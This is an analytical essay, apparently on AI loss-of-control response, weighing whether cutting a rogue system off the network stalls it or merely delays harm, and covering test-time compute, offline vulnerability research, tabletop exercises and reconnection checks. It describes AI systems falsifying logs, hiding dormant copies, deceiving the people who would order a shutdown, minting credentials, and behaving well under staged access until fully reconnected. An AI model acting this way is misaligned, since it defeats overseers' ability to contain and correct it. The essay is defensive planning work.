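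Self-contained tasks provide their own feedback. A system can propose a step in a proof, have a proof checker reject it, and try another within seconds. This is also learning by doing, but it happens entirely inside the machine. Scientific American links AI companies' long interest in mathematics to the field's objectivity. OpenAI's 88-hour solution of the Navier–Stokes problem shows how far a system can get this way, and the system would still have had the proof checker if its network connection had been cut.

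But fewer tasks are self-contained than it might seem. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, the engineer jay kruer (2026) calls the Navier-Stokes problem an absolute best case for AI agents. Mathematicians had spent decades checking the statement of the problem, it was easy to translate into a form that a computer can check, and experts had carefully examined the program that does the checking. Most work has no such exact description of success, and writing one takes a lot of work. kruer says a typical processor project has about three times as many engineers specifying and checking the design as creating it. An isolated system that has to write its own tests will catch only the mistakes it thought to test for.

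When a task relies on a copy, much depends on how good the copy is. A stored program is as good as the original, because the same version behaves the same way on another machine with the same settings. Running it is a real experiment, and a system can run it thousands of times an hour, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow, so Kelly's objection to thinkism has little force here. Documents are less reliable because they only describe the thing under study, and rereading an out-of-date staff directory won't correct it.

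Even with a good copy, the system has to decide what to look for. AI research is a useful test of this because most of its experiments run on computers, and a developer's research site already holds the models, data and code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about how to detect when a model that works with tables is given unexpected data. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credits for chips, and access to the open web. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would conference submissions, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

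The agents did all the engineering without help, but they abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They rejected promising ideas after trying them on small or artificial datasets, and stopped with hours left and more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent. The AI reviewers they asked for criticism never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

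These agents stalled even though they had the whole web and plenty of criticism, much of it the same as the human reviewers later made. They stalled because they lacked the judgment to use what they had, and a better model could have that judgment without any connection. Kirgis and colleagues tested only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and companies have released stronger models since. So the study gives some reason to think that an isolated system would waste much of its time, but it doesn't show that isolation would be the cause.

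The case for an early stall is much stronger for tasks that depend on live responses from outside the system. Persuading someone usually means hearing their objections and answering them. An isolated system could have one copy play the person while another practices, but the imitation would draw only on what the model had already learned about that person. Trading poses a similar problem, because prices depend on what other traders do next and may move in response to the system's own trades. In a laboratory, the system needs someone to mix the chemicals and then has to wait for the result.

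This argument is weaker if the system is only partly cut off. If an operator still reads the screen and types replies, the system has the live contact it needs to persuade that operator, but not the contact it needs to run a laboratory or trade.

Tasks can also change category. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan ask what stands in the way of testing drugs on computers instead of in slow clinical trials. A simulation that accurately predicted patients' reactions would turn some live work into copy-based work. Somebody would first have to collect the data to build and check the simulation, but once it was on the local disk, the system could still use it after a network cut.

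### Harm that needs little contact

The best reply to the stall view is that a system may be able to do serious harm with very few live tasks. Kelly's examples are curing cancer, ending aging and achieving nuclear fusion. These all require making something complicated work, which usually takes more knowledge than breaking something. Many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe occur because people must learn to use a technology and organizations must adapt to it, but an attacker does not need the victim to adopt anything.

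An isolated system might, for example, study a stored copy of a widely used program, find a fault in it, and write and test an attack, all without outside contact. It could also look for a mathematical weakness in an encryption method. It would carry out the plan only after reconnecting, and that step might take minutes.

This reply works well for attacks on computers, because the attacker can prepare on copies of the target. It works less well for a biological weapon, which would still require laboratory work, or for holding power over a country, which would require constant dealings with people who react in unexpected ways. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that the severity of such risks depends on a system's outside access, its persistence and the safeguards around it, as well as its capability. They also warn against treating exceptional performance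 on a cognitive task as evidence of a complete path to extinction.

Supporters of the stall view would have to show either that useful results run out well before a typical cut ends, or that seriously harmful plans need live contact at many points. Researchers could test the first claim by giving agents a copy of an ordinary company's systems with no outside connection and counting the new weaknesses they find each day. If the count fell close to zero by the third day, a longer cut would give the system little more to work with. Researchers could also repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues without web access. If the grades stayed the same, lack of contact would not be limiting the agents.

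Those who think that disconnecting the system only postpones the harm would have to describe a complete plan, in which the system prepares using only what is inside the boundary and then finishes the steps that need the network before responders can stop it. Finding a fault offline would not be enough, because the system would still have to reach a machine with that fault before somebody repaired it.

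## The view that the delay helps defenders more

Some writers accept that a network cut may only postpone harm, but think the delay is very valuable because people can use the time too. They can look for copies of the system, cancel its passwords, repair the software it might attack and read what it left on disk, and then stop the computation itself. If they repair the software before the connection returns, a weakness the system found in it while isolated is no longer useful. On this view, the serious mistake is to cut the network and leave the system running.

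Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, splits the response into two steps. "Containment" takes away something the system needs to act or spread, such as its network connection, data centers or power. The system may survive this step. "Threat neutralization" then removes the danger, and responders have to finish it before they relax the containment. Gruetzemacher writes that reconnecting the system too soon "essentially resets the clock." Those who think a cut only postpones harm would agree, but they doubt that responders will finish the second step in time.

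Most of the paper is about incidents in which governments shut down networks or power across whole regions. Isolating a single data center falls in the mildest of its three classes. The two steps come in the same order at any scale, but the second is much easier in one building whose owner cooperates.

### What people can do during a cut

While a system is connected, it can react to responders. It can copy itself to another machine while they search the first, or use one stolen password to create three more. No one could list all the credentials that the agent in Colgan and colleagues' example made for itself. After a full cut, the system can't create more. Responders can cancel every credential issued through the affected accounts and give new ones to people who prove who they are. This would annoy a lot of staff, but responders wouldn't need to work out which credentials the agent had.

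Isolation also makes copies of the system easier to find, because the isolated site can't send out new ones. Copies sent out before the connection was cut can still multiply, so isolation helps most when responders act early.

The system's stored records may be the most useful thing inside the boundary. If the system spent a week looking for faults in common software to exploit and saved its findings, responders who read the disk would have a list of what to repair. They can't count on this, since the system may have altered its records or reached conclusions that it never wrote down.

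RAND asked people to rehearse some of these decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which a total of 50 participants played the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security. About a third were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts. In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own and were spreading around the world.

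The participants' first problem was that the right response depended on the culprit. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if an AI had done it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they couldn't do both. So they looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense in either case, including isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure. They also wanted to capture versions of the AI model and study them.

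An exercise like this records what informed people would try, but can't show that it would work. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half, because the agents had already spread so far. That is a good reason to isolate a suspect site before anyone is sure what happened there, since the site can be reconnected if the suspicion is wrong, while a week of spread usually can't be reversed.

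### A race between repairs and discoveries

How much defenders gain depends on how fast each side works. Suppose that when the cut begins, there are 100 weaknesses in the outside world that the system could use after reconnection. Defenders repair 5% of those left each day, which means five on the first day and fewer later on, as the remaining ones get harder to find. Meanwhile the isolated system studies the software stored on its side of the cut and finds *n* new weaknesses a day, all of which the defenders miss. After *t* days the total is

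100 × 0.95^*t* + *n* × *t*

After 30 days, about 21 of the original weaknesses remain. If the system finds two new ones a day, the total is about 81, and the defenders are better off than when they cut the system off from the network. If it finds three a day, the total is about 111, and they are worse off. They break even at about 2.6 a day.

| What happens during the cut | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
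|---|---|---|---|
| Responders halt the system at the start | 60 | 21 | 5 |
| The system finds 2 a day | 80 | 81 | 125 |
| The system finds 3 a day | 90 | 111 | 185 |
| The system finds 3 a day, and defenders repair 5% of those daily too | 84 | 69 | 62 |

A longer cut doesn't always help defenders if the system keeps running. If it finds two new weaknesses a day, the total falls to about 76 on day 18, then rises and passes 100 on day 46. At three a day, the lowest total is about 90, on day 10. But if responders halt the system, every extra day helps them, and even a late halt helps a lot. A system that finds three a day and runs for only the first two days leaves a total of about 27 on day 30, compared with 111 if nobody stops it.

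These numbers are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions. One is that defenders never discover the faults the system finds during the cut. If they also repair 5% of those each day, the total on day 30 is 69, and it approaches 60 as the cut continues. The day-30 total is also 69 if instead the system starts by finding three faults a day and that rate falls by 5% daily, as people who expect it to stall would predict. But a system that got better at finding faults during the cut could overtake defenders who were ahead for the first two weeks.

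Counting weaknesses also treats them as equally dangerous, when an attacker may need only one. Suppose the system has a 1% chance of succeeding through each weakness, independently of the rest. With 100 weaknesses, its chance of at least one success is 63%. Cutting them to 81 reduces this only to 56%, while cutting them to 21 reduces it to 19%. If the chance for each weakness is 10%, even 21 weaknesses give the system an 89% chance of at least one success. Defenders therefore need a much bigger lead than the totals suggest, unless they repair the most dangerous weaknesses first.

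However, comparing the result with 100 makes the cut look worse than it was. A system that stayed connected for those 30 days would also have looked for weaknesses, with far more software to study, and could have used each one as soon as it found it. Although a total of 111 means that defenders lost ground during the cut, they would not necessarily have done better without it.

### If defenders waste the time

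This view also assumes that defenders start work immediately, and they may not. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that international negotiations went too slowly during the simulated crisis, and that governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) point out that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without them, people have to debate whether there is an emergency before they can respond.

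Such arguments delay repairs. If defenders in the race spend ten days on them before starting repairs, about 36 of the original weaknesses remain on day 30 instead of 21. Two new weaknesses a day bring the total to 96, which eliminates nearly all of the gain. If the delay lasted 13 days, they would have done better to reconnect a halted system on the first day.

Defenders may also not know what to repair. According to Smith and colleagues, participants in RAND's exercises wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure so they could unplug it. They didn't have one and fell back on the government's standard list of critical sectors, which covers much of the economy.

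People who hold this view reply that the most valuable steps don't require much knowledge of the system. Responders can replace all the credentials without knowing which ones it stole, and restore machines from backups without knowing what it changed. Above all, they can halt the system without understanding it. Once it has stopped, their lack of knowledge matters less, because the system can't keep planning or improving while they investigate.

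I find no gap in this reply where responders control the hardware.

The argument is much weaker where nobody cooperative controls the system, as when carriers cut off a site whose operator refuses to act. Responders then have to rely on repairs alone, which they know least about. Somani and colleagues add that containment may not work at all if the system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They recommend that developers set out in advance who escalates an incident and when, practice the process regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

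People may also disagree about whether they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could cause such a disagreement by persuading or deceiving the people who would order a shutdown. A full network cut helps because the system can then reach only the people in the building.

### How cuts end

National internet shutdowns give some idea of how long people will put up with being cut off, what it costs and who decides to end it. Iran had two in 2026. According to traffic measurements by the internet company Cloudflare (2026), the first began on January 8, and traffic began to recover more fully on January 27. The second began on February 28, as the United States and Israel attacked the country, and lasted 87 days, until access was partially restored on May 26. Traffic fell to well under 1% of its earlier level. Al-Monitor's *Iran partially restores internet after 88-day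 blackout* (2026) calls the second shutdown one of the longest outages ever.

ASL19 (2026) estimated that the two shutdowns, which had lasted a total of 66 days by mid-April, had caused more than $2.5 billion in direct damage, or about $38 million a day. The economist Hassan Mansur gave the German broadcaster DW an official Iranian figure of $37.7 million a day and said the disruption affected around 70% of businesses. At that daily rate, the second shutdown alone cost about $3.3 billion, not counting indirect damage.

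Iran did not disconnect everything. Factnameh (2026), in *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran*, reports that domestic services kept running on the country's National Information Network. SBS's *'An old move'* describes a slow intranet with a few basic services and state-controlled news and messaging. Reuters (2026) reported that a few citizens also kept expensive access to the outside. An AI system inside the country would have been far from completely cut off. It could have kept using domestic servers, and anyone with outside access could have carried messages for it.

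Even this much depended on the state's control of the cables. In September, a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink's satellite internet spread widely, the government could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). Responders who miss a satellite link at a data center would likewise have to cut the power.

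Iran's internet shutdown ended amid a dispute over who could end it. Filterwatch (2026) reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a committee on internet policy on May 12, and that its first resolution called for restoring access. Arab News' *Iran partially restores Internet access after months-long shutdown* adds that the judiciary suspended the committee on May 26, and that a member of parliament said the final decision belonged to the Supreme National Security Council. Access began to return the same day. If officials disagreed similarly about an isolated AI system, the faction that wanted it back could reconnect it while the others were still examining it.

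January's shutdown also ended unevenly. Cloudflare saw a little traffic return on January 21 and disappear just over 24 hours later. It saw another brief return on January 25. A day of access makes little difference to a shopkeeper, but it could be enough for a system that has already finished its plans.

Iran's government was trying to control information in wartime, and an elected government under pressure from businesses might end a shutdown much sooner. But isolating one data center costs far less than isolating 90 million people, so responders could keep it up for longer. The pressure to reconnect would come mainly from the system's own users.

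A June 2026 episode gives a sense of that pressure, although it involved neither a loss of control nor a network cut. The US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from supplying two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, and the company disabled them for everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologized to customers, said the order was probably a misunderstanding, and was already working to restore access. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, about three weeks after the suspension, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

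Some of those customers were defenders. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticizes the order for denying the models to allied specialists who protect critical infrastructure. If defenders depend on the system they have cut off, or on others like it, their repairs slow down. In the race, a drop in the repair rate from 5% a day to 3% would wipe out their whole gain against a system that finds two new weaknesses a day.

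People can also reconnect a system by mistake because nothing seems wrong. Gruetzemacher expects that a rogue AI still present after containment would probably stay hidden, and that people would be very tempted to restore what they had shut down. A month without visible trouble after disconnection is therefore poor evidence that the system is safe.

### Making a cut affordable

If most cuts end early because of the harm they cause, reducing that harm gives defenders more time. This is the main idea behind Gruetzemacher's case for resilience, which includes reserves of food and medicine and backup sources of power. Leaders who know people can live through a shutdown are more likely to order one when they need it. Participants in RAND's exercises also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care.

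Gruetzemacher proposes that the harm needed to justify a measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure would do. At Iran's official daily cost, a 30-day national shutdown costs about $1.1 billion. A simple calculation of expected losses would justify that shutdown if it prevented a 1% chance of a $113 billion disaster. If preparation halved the cost, a 0.5% chance of the same disaster would be enough. Prepared societies can therefore act on weaker evidence, which is usually all they have early in an incident. For a single company, preparation might mean keeping a second supplier or staff who can do the work by hand.

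The paper also claims that resilience could deter an AI system from trying to take control by making it less sure of success. The claim applies only to a system that deliberately works against people and weighs its chances, and the paper offers no experiment to support it. Gruetzemacher also accepts that a system may take significant risks if it expects its developer to replace it soon. Such a system has little to lose, and the prospect of harsh containment may make it act sooner. The argument about cost is stronger because it holds whatever the system expects.

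### What to require before reconnection

Responders could set several conditions for restoring a connection, although the AI Kill Switch Act would not require any test. The first is that the system has stopped, with no loop or scheduled job still calling the model.

Next, defenders could wipe the machines and load a version of the model saved before the trouble began. This removes anything the system learned or wrote while it was cut off. But they need to know when the trouble began, and if an agent has falsified its logs for weeks, a recent backup may be useless. An older version may have the same faults if they came from its original training. Giving it the same task and permissions could lead to the same incident again.

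Defenders also have to examine the storage, including notes, scheduled jobs and any program set to start when the network returns. Gruetzemacher warns that a system might have hidden dormant copies on other devices before the cut, ready to restart when containment eases, so defenders have to search those devices too. The paper suggests first restarting machines in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. Replacing the hardware would give nearly complete confidence, but Gruetzemacher doubts that a society would pay to replace its networks and computers. A company could more easily afford to replace one rack.

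How strict the measures should be depends on what went wrong. For accidents, such as several AI systems setting each other off, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. If a system is working against its operators, each measure should stay in place until they have verified that the danger is gone.

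Access can then return in stages, as it did for Anthropic's models, though for different reasons. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after two weeks of negotiations, the government first let the company restore Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted cyber defenders while Fable 5 stayed off. *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the wider return was gradual across Anthropic's platforms and came with a new classifier, a program that screens for attempts to misuse the model.

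Responders could reconnect an isolated system in stages, starting with a single monitored connection to a server that holds nothing valuable. If the system misbehaves there, they can disconnect it again with little harm done. This approach is good at catching accidental faults and careless systems, but a patient system could behave well until it had full access. Staged access is therefore a poor substitute for halting the system and searching its storage first.

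## How much longer thinking buys

The three views first disagree about what a system gains from more time to think. Researchers have measured these gains quite carefully, mainly because AI companies want to know how much computing power to use on a hard question.

This kind of computing is usually called test-time compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines it as extra computation a model uses on a specific question after training. It requires only inference, which keeps running after a network cut.

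### One long attempt or many separate ones

Test-time compute takes two main forms. A model can reason for longer in a single attempt, writing out more steps and correcting itself along the way. Or many copies can attempt the same problem separately. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

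If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 16 attempts give a 56% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give more than 99%. But if each attempt has a 0.01% chance, 100 attempts give only a 1% chance of at least one success.

Something then has to pick out the successful attempts. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this. Without a verifier, the roughly five right answers among the 100 attempts are mixed in with about 95 wrong ones. Choosing the most common answer works only if the wrong answers mostly differ from one another.

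*FineVerify* (2026) compared ways of choosing among several answers on a test in which agents search for obscure facts. Its own method splits each question into smaller ones and checks every candidate answer against the evidence for each. With this method, accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16. Choosing the most common answer barely changed accuracy, because so many wrong answers looked plausible. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar gap in mathematics and code. As the number of attempts increased, the share of problems with at least one right answer kept growing, while the accuracy of voting leveled off well below it.

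*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a mix of search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Giving the models four attempts instead of one increased the share of tasks with at least one right answer by about half. But the models often failed to recognize the right answer among their own attempts, and GPT-5, used as an outside judge, generally did worse than they did.

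When Li and colleagues made agents keep working, accuracy usually rose at first and then leveled off or fell, partly because the accumulated text interfered with answers the agents had already got right. For the open model Qwen3-235B, extra work on search tasks stopped producing a significant gain once the text reached about 112,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Most of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may keep benefiting from extra work for longer. Still, a system that works for a month will produce far more text than any model can read at once, so it will have to restart many times and rely on its notes.

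### Thinking before the question arrives

A system waiting for reconnection doesn't yet know exactly what situation it will face. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, tested an early version of this problem by giving models the background to a question before the question itself. If *c* is the background, *q* the question and *a* the answer, the model works in two stages:

*S*(*c*) → *c*′

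*T*(*q*, *c*′) → *a*

In the first stage, the model rewrites the background as *c*′, adding conclusions that might be useful later. In the second, it uses *c*′ to answer the question, which takes less thinking.

In one problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four counters from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Before seeing the question, a model can work out that Bob wins when the starting number of counters leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by five. The question is how many starting numbers up to 2,024 let Bob win, so a model that has worked this out only has to count them.

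Lin and colleagues made two datasets by splitting existing mathematics problems in this way. Stateful GSM-Symbolic contains 7,500 school-level word problems, and Stateful AIME contains 60 problems from a difficult competition for high-school students. On both, models that had prepared needed only about a fifth as much thinking after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. Extra preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the first dataset and 18% on the second. The gains had a limit here too, since five parallel drafts of *c*′ generally beat ten on the school problems.

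Preparation helped more as questions became easier to predict. Lin and colleagues measured predictability by calculating the probability another model assigned to each question, given the background. The more predictable questions were also simpler, which may explain part of the result.

Preparation did not help much when the model had plenty of time afterward. On the school problems, models with a large budget for thinking after the question did slightly better without preparation, perhaps because the extra notes distracted them. On a software task, preparation reduced later thinking by about a third at small budgets but made results worse at large ones. These experiments suggest that preparing offline mainly makes a system faster once it reconnects. That helps a lot if responders are watching and may disconnect it again within an hour. It helps less if the system stays connected for weeks,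 because it could do most of the same thinking then.

Agents can also plan during shorter waits. *IdleSpec* (2026) has an agent draft plans while it waits for a tool, such as a web search or a program, to return a result. Some plans assume the step will succeed and others assume it will fail. The agent uses them as suggestions once the result arrives. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, average accuracy on two tests of general-purpose agents rose from 50.5% to 55.6%. Accuracy rose by six points on tasks with a moderate amount of waiting and by seven on those with the most, so the extra waiting helped little.

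The drafts helped less when the agent had to follow them. On one test, a small model got 65% right when it treated its drafts as suggestions and 57% when it had to use them. With the method from *Sleep-time Compute*, the model's average fell below that of an agent that did nothing while waiting, because wrong guesses about the future misled it. An isolated system has the same problem on a larger scale, since a detailed plan for a situation that doesn't arise can be worse than no plan.

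Companies now sell something similar. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming," a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes and successful methods, then revises the agent's notes. The legal AI company Harvey reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in its own tests. The announcement doesn't describe those tests, so the figure is hard to interpret. Like other scheduled jobs, dreaming could continue during a network cut.

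### The Navier–Stokes run

The experiments so far involve minutes or hours of thinking. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much larger effort. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

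The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Work on this problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, out of 4.9 million and 300 billion for all the problems OpenAI tried.

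The run had stored web pages and a proof checker, so it resembles the case of an AI system cut off from the network at a well-equipped research site, except that OpenAI's staff intervened several times.

| Stage | What the staff did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and picked all the open ones plus a few others | Nothing yet |
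| Dividing the work | Asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down | Searched for proofs |
| An easier problem | Added a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out friction | Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours |
| Changing course | Moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a further-trained model | Continued with the new material |
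| Pooling ideas | Used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to other groups | Produced the ideas, then the final proof |

An isolated system could take over some of this work. If one agent had permission to assign jobs to chips, it could split the other agents among different problems, compare their results and move them to the most promising problem. The system could not count on receiving a better model halfway through, since somebody would have to train one inside the boundary.

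The system also wouldn't hear the rumor. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had in fact solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes, but the news was enough to make OpenAI try. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compares this to computer security, where a rumor of a fault in a program can be enough for people to send their agents looking for it. Without such rumors, a system cut off from the network has to guess which problems are worth the effort.

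The agents also started from a good deal of published work. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relies heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. They had already shown that a fluid can break down under a badly behaved force, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI's models benefited from drafts that he and Alpöge entered into Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. According to Scientific American, OpenAI said its agents solved the Euler problem by totally different means from the two mathematicians, though the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar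 to theirs.

This was also a very large amount of computing. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that it cost several million dollars. Generating 130 billion tokens in 88 hours takes a rate of about 410,000 a second. A smaller site running at 1% of that rate would need a year to generate as many, so a week offline allows far less thinking on a rented rack than in a leading developer's data center.

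### An attack on HAWK

A much cheaper effort produced a result more clearly relevant to security. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that agents running Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs.

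The agents worked in a closed environment with mathematical software and published papers. One researcher supervised them, mostly by advising them on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checks. The researcher was not a specialist in the relevant branch of cryptography (The Hacker News, 2026).

Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no one's data at risk. It roughly halved the strength of HAWK's keys, although the larger keys remain impractical to break. Longer keys would restore the security but make HAWK too inefficient to compete with other methods, and its designers withdrew it from the US standards process.

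As with Navier–Stokes, people had already come close to finding the attack. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Daan van Gent, who had been working toward an attack and believes that only one modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, adds that the attack extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. The result is still relevant to a network cut, because an isolated system with a stored library of research could look for other attacks that people have nearly found.

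Having many agents helped in an unexpected way. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and made it work. A single agent might have dropped the idea for good.

Anthropic also had Claude look for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude took about a week and a billion output tokens, and found the main idea after days of searching. The researcher had to intervene several times, because the agents first declared the problem impossible and later tried to switch to a different cipher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Unlike the HAWK attack, the AES attack requires far too much computing for anyone to test it by running it. An isolated system with a result like this would have a plan it couldn't fully trust, even if other copies of the same model approved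 it.

### A compiler written without internet access

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had no internet access. They wrote a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into instructions for a processor. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of the Linux operating system.

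Whenever one of the agents finished a session, a simple loop started a new one, in which the agent read the notes from earlier sessions. This got around the limit on how much text a model can handle at once, and the agents ran for nearly 2,000 sessions.

Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests. Carlini found that the verifier had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. When they began breaking old features while adding new ones, Carlini set up stricter checks. At first, each agent could work on a different failed test. But building Linux was one enormous task, and all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini got them working in parallel again by using GCC, an established compiler, to build most of Linux, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part of the rest.

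So the agents didn't need the network, but they needed good tests, a working compiler (GCC) for comparison, and a person who noticed when they were stuck. A newer model might write better tests for itself. A system cut off from the network would need the test suites and GCC already on its disk.

By the end, more work was no longer helping much. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining weaknesses, but new features and repairs often broke something else. The agents never managed to make one component small enough to start Linux on ordinary PC processors, so they used GCC for that part. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could produce a compiler that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any large real project. For this task, switching to the newer model helped more than additional days would have.

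### What each doubling adds

On many tests, performance rises by a roughly fixed amount each time the thinking doubles. If a system has already thought about a problem for *h* hours and gets another *t*, the number of doublings is

log₂(1 + *t* / *h*)

A system that has thought for 10 hours doubles its total thinking time about 1.8 times with one more day and 6.2 times with one more month. A second month doubles it only once more, from 730 hours to 1,450.

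| Thinking already done | One more day | A month | A second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.6 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 hours | 1.8 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 hours | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The first days of a network cut therefore matter most when the system has just started on a problem. If it had already worked on the same plan for six weeks, another day would barely improve it.

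How much a doubling helps depends on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models for the UK AI Security Institute. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token limit from one million to ten million increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so each doubling added about 3.5 points. If that rate continued, the system that had already worked for 10 hours would gain 6 points from another day, 22 from another month and 3.5 from a second month. But the gain varied widely between models, and the test used only 12 problems.

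Other tasks gave different results. On medical questions, doubling the token budget more than nine times added only 0.3 points. On a software test that already allowed a large budget, nearly doubling it also added 0.3. But in 71 cybersecurity exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Three of the five models that attempted a longer simulated attack on a network were still improving at 100 million. Because attacks on computers need little outside contact, the cybersecurity results are worrying evidence against an early stall.

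McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solved more of the hard problems and used large budgets better. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off earlier than most of the others. On one test of expert knowledge, repeated attempts added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they weren't. This feedback made no significant difference on FrontierMath.

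*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that longer thinking helped even less when agents tried to improve other models. On the hardest task, about 14 million additional tokens led to one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agents used the extra effort to refine their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one.

Diminishing returns from thinking change the balance between repairs and discoveries. In this example, there are again 100 weaknesses and defenders repair 5% a day, but the isolated system finds 10 new ones each time its total thinking time doubles, starting from 10 hours. The number of weaknesses rises to about 116 on day 3, falls below 100 on day 14, and reaches 83 by day 30. A cut of a few days is the worst choice here, unlike when discoveries are steady, because the system has already made its fastest gains and the defenders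 have barely begun repairs.

### When one idea is enough

The steady gains are averages over many problems. Suppose a test has ten problems that take about an hour each, ten that take two hours, ten that take four, and so on. Each doubling of thinking time adds ten solved problems, although each problem goes from unsolved to solved all at once. A graph of progress on Navier–Stokes, for example, would have stayed at zero for 88 hours and then jumped to one.

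If a system needs only one breakthrough, its later days may be nearly as useful as its first. With a constant 1% chance each day of finding the key idea, it has a 26% chance of success within 30 days, and a second month adds 19 percentage points. Under the doubling pattern, the second month adds only about a sixth as much as the first. But the constant chance assumes that the system keeps trying new approaches, which the agents in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* mostly didn't do.

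Nobody knows what the daily chance would be, because companies mostly report their successes. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, each for less than $2,000, that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that the company didn't say how many others it had tried without success. The September run also covered every open Millennium Prize problem, and OpenAI announced a solution to only one of them.

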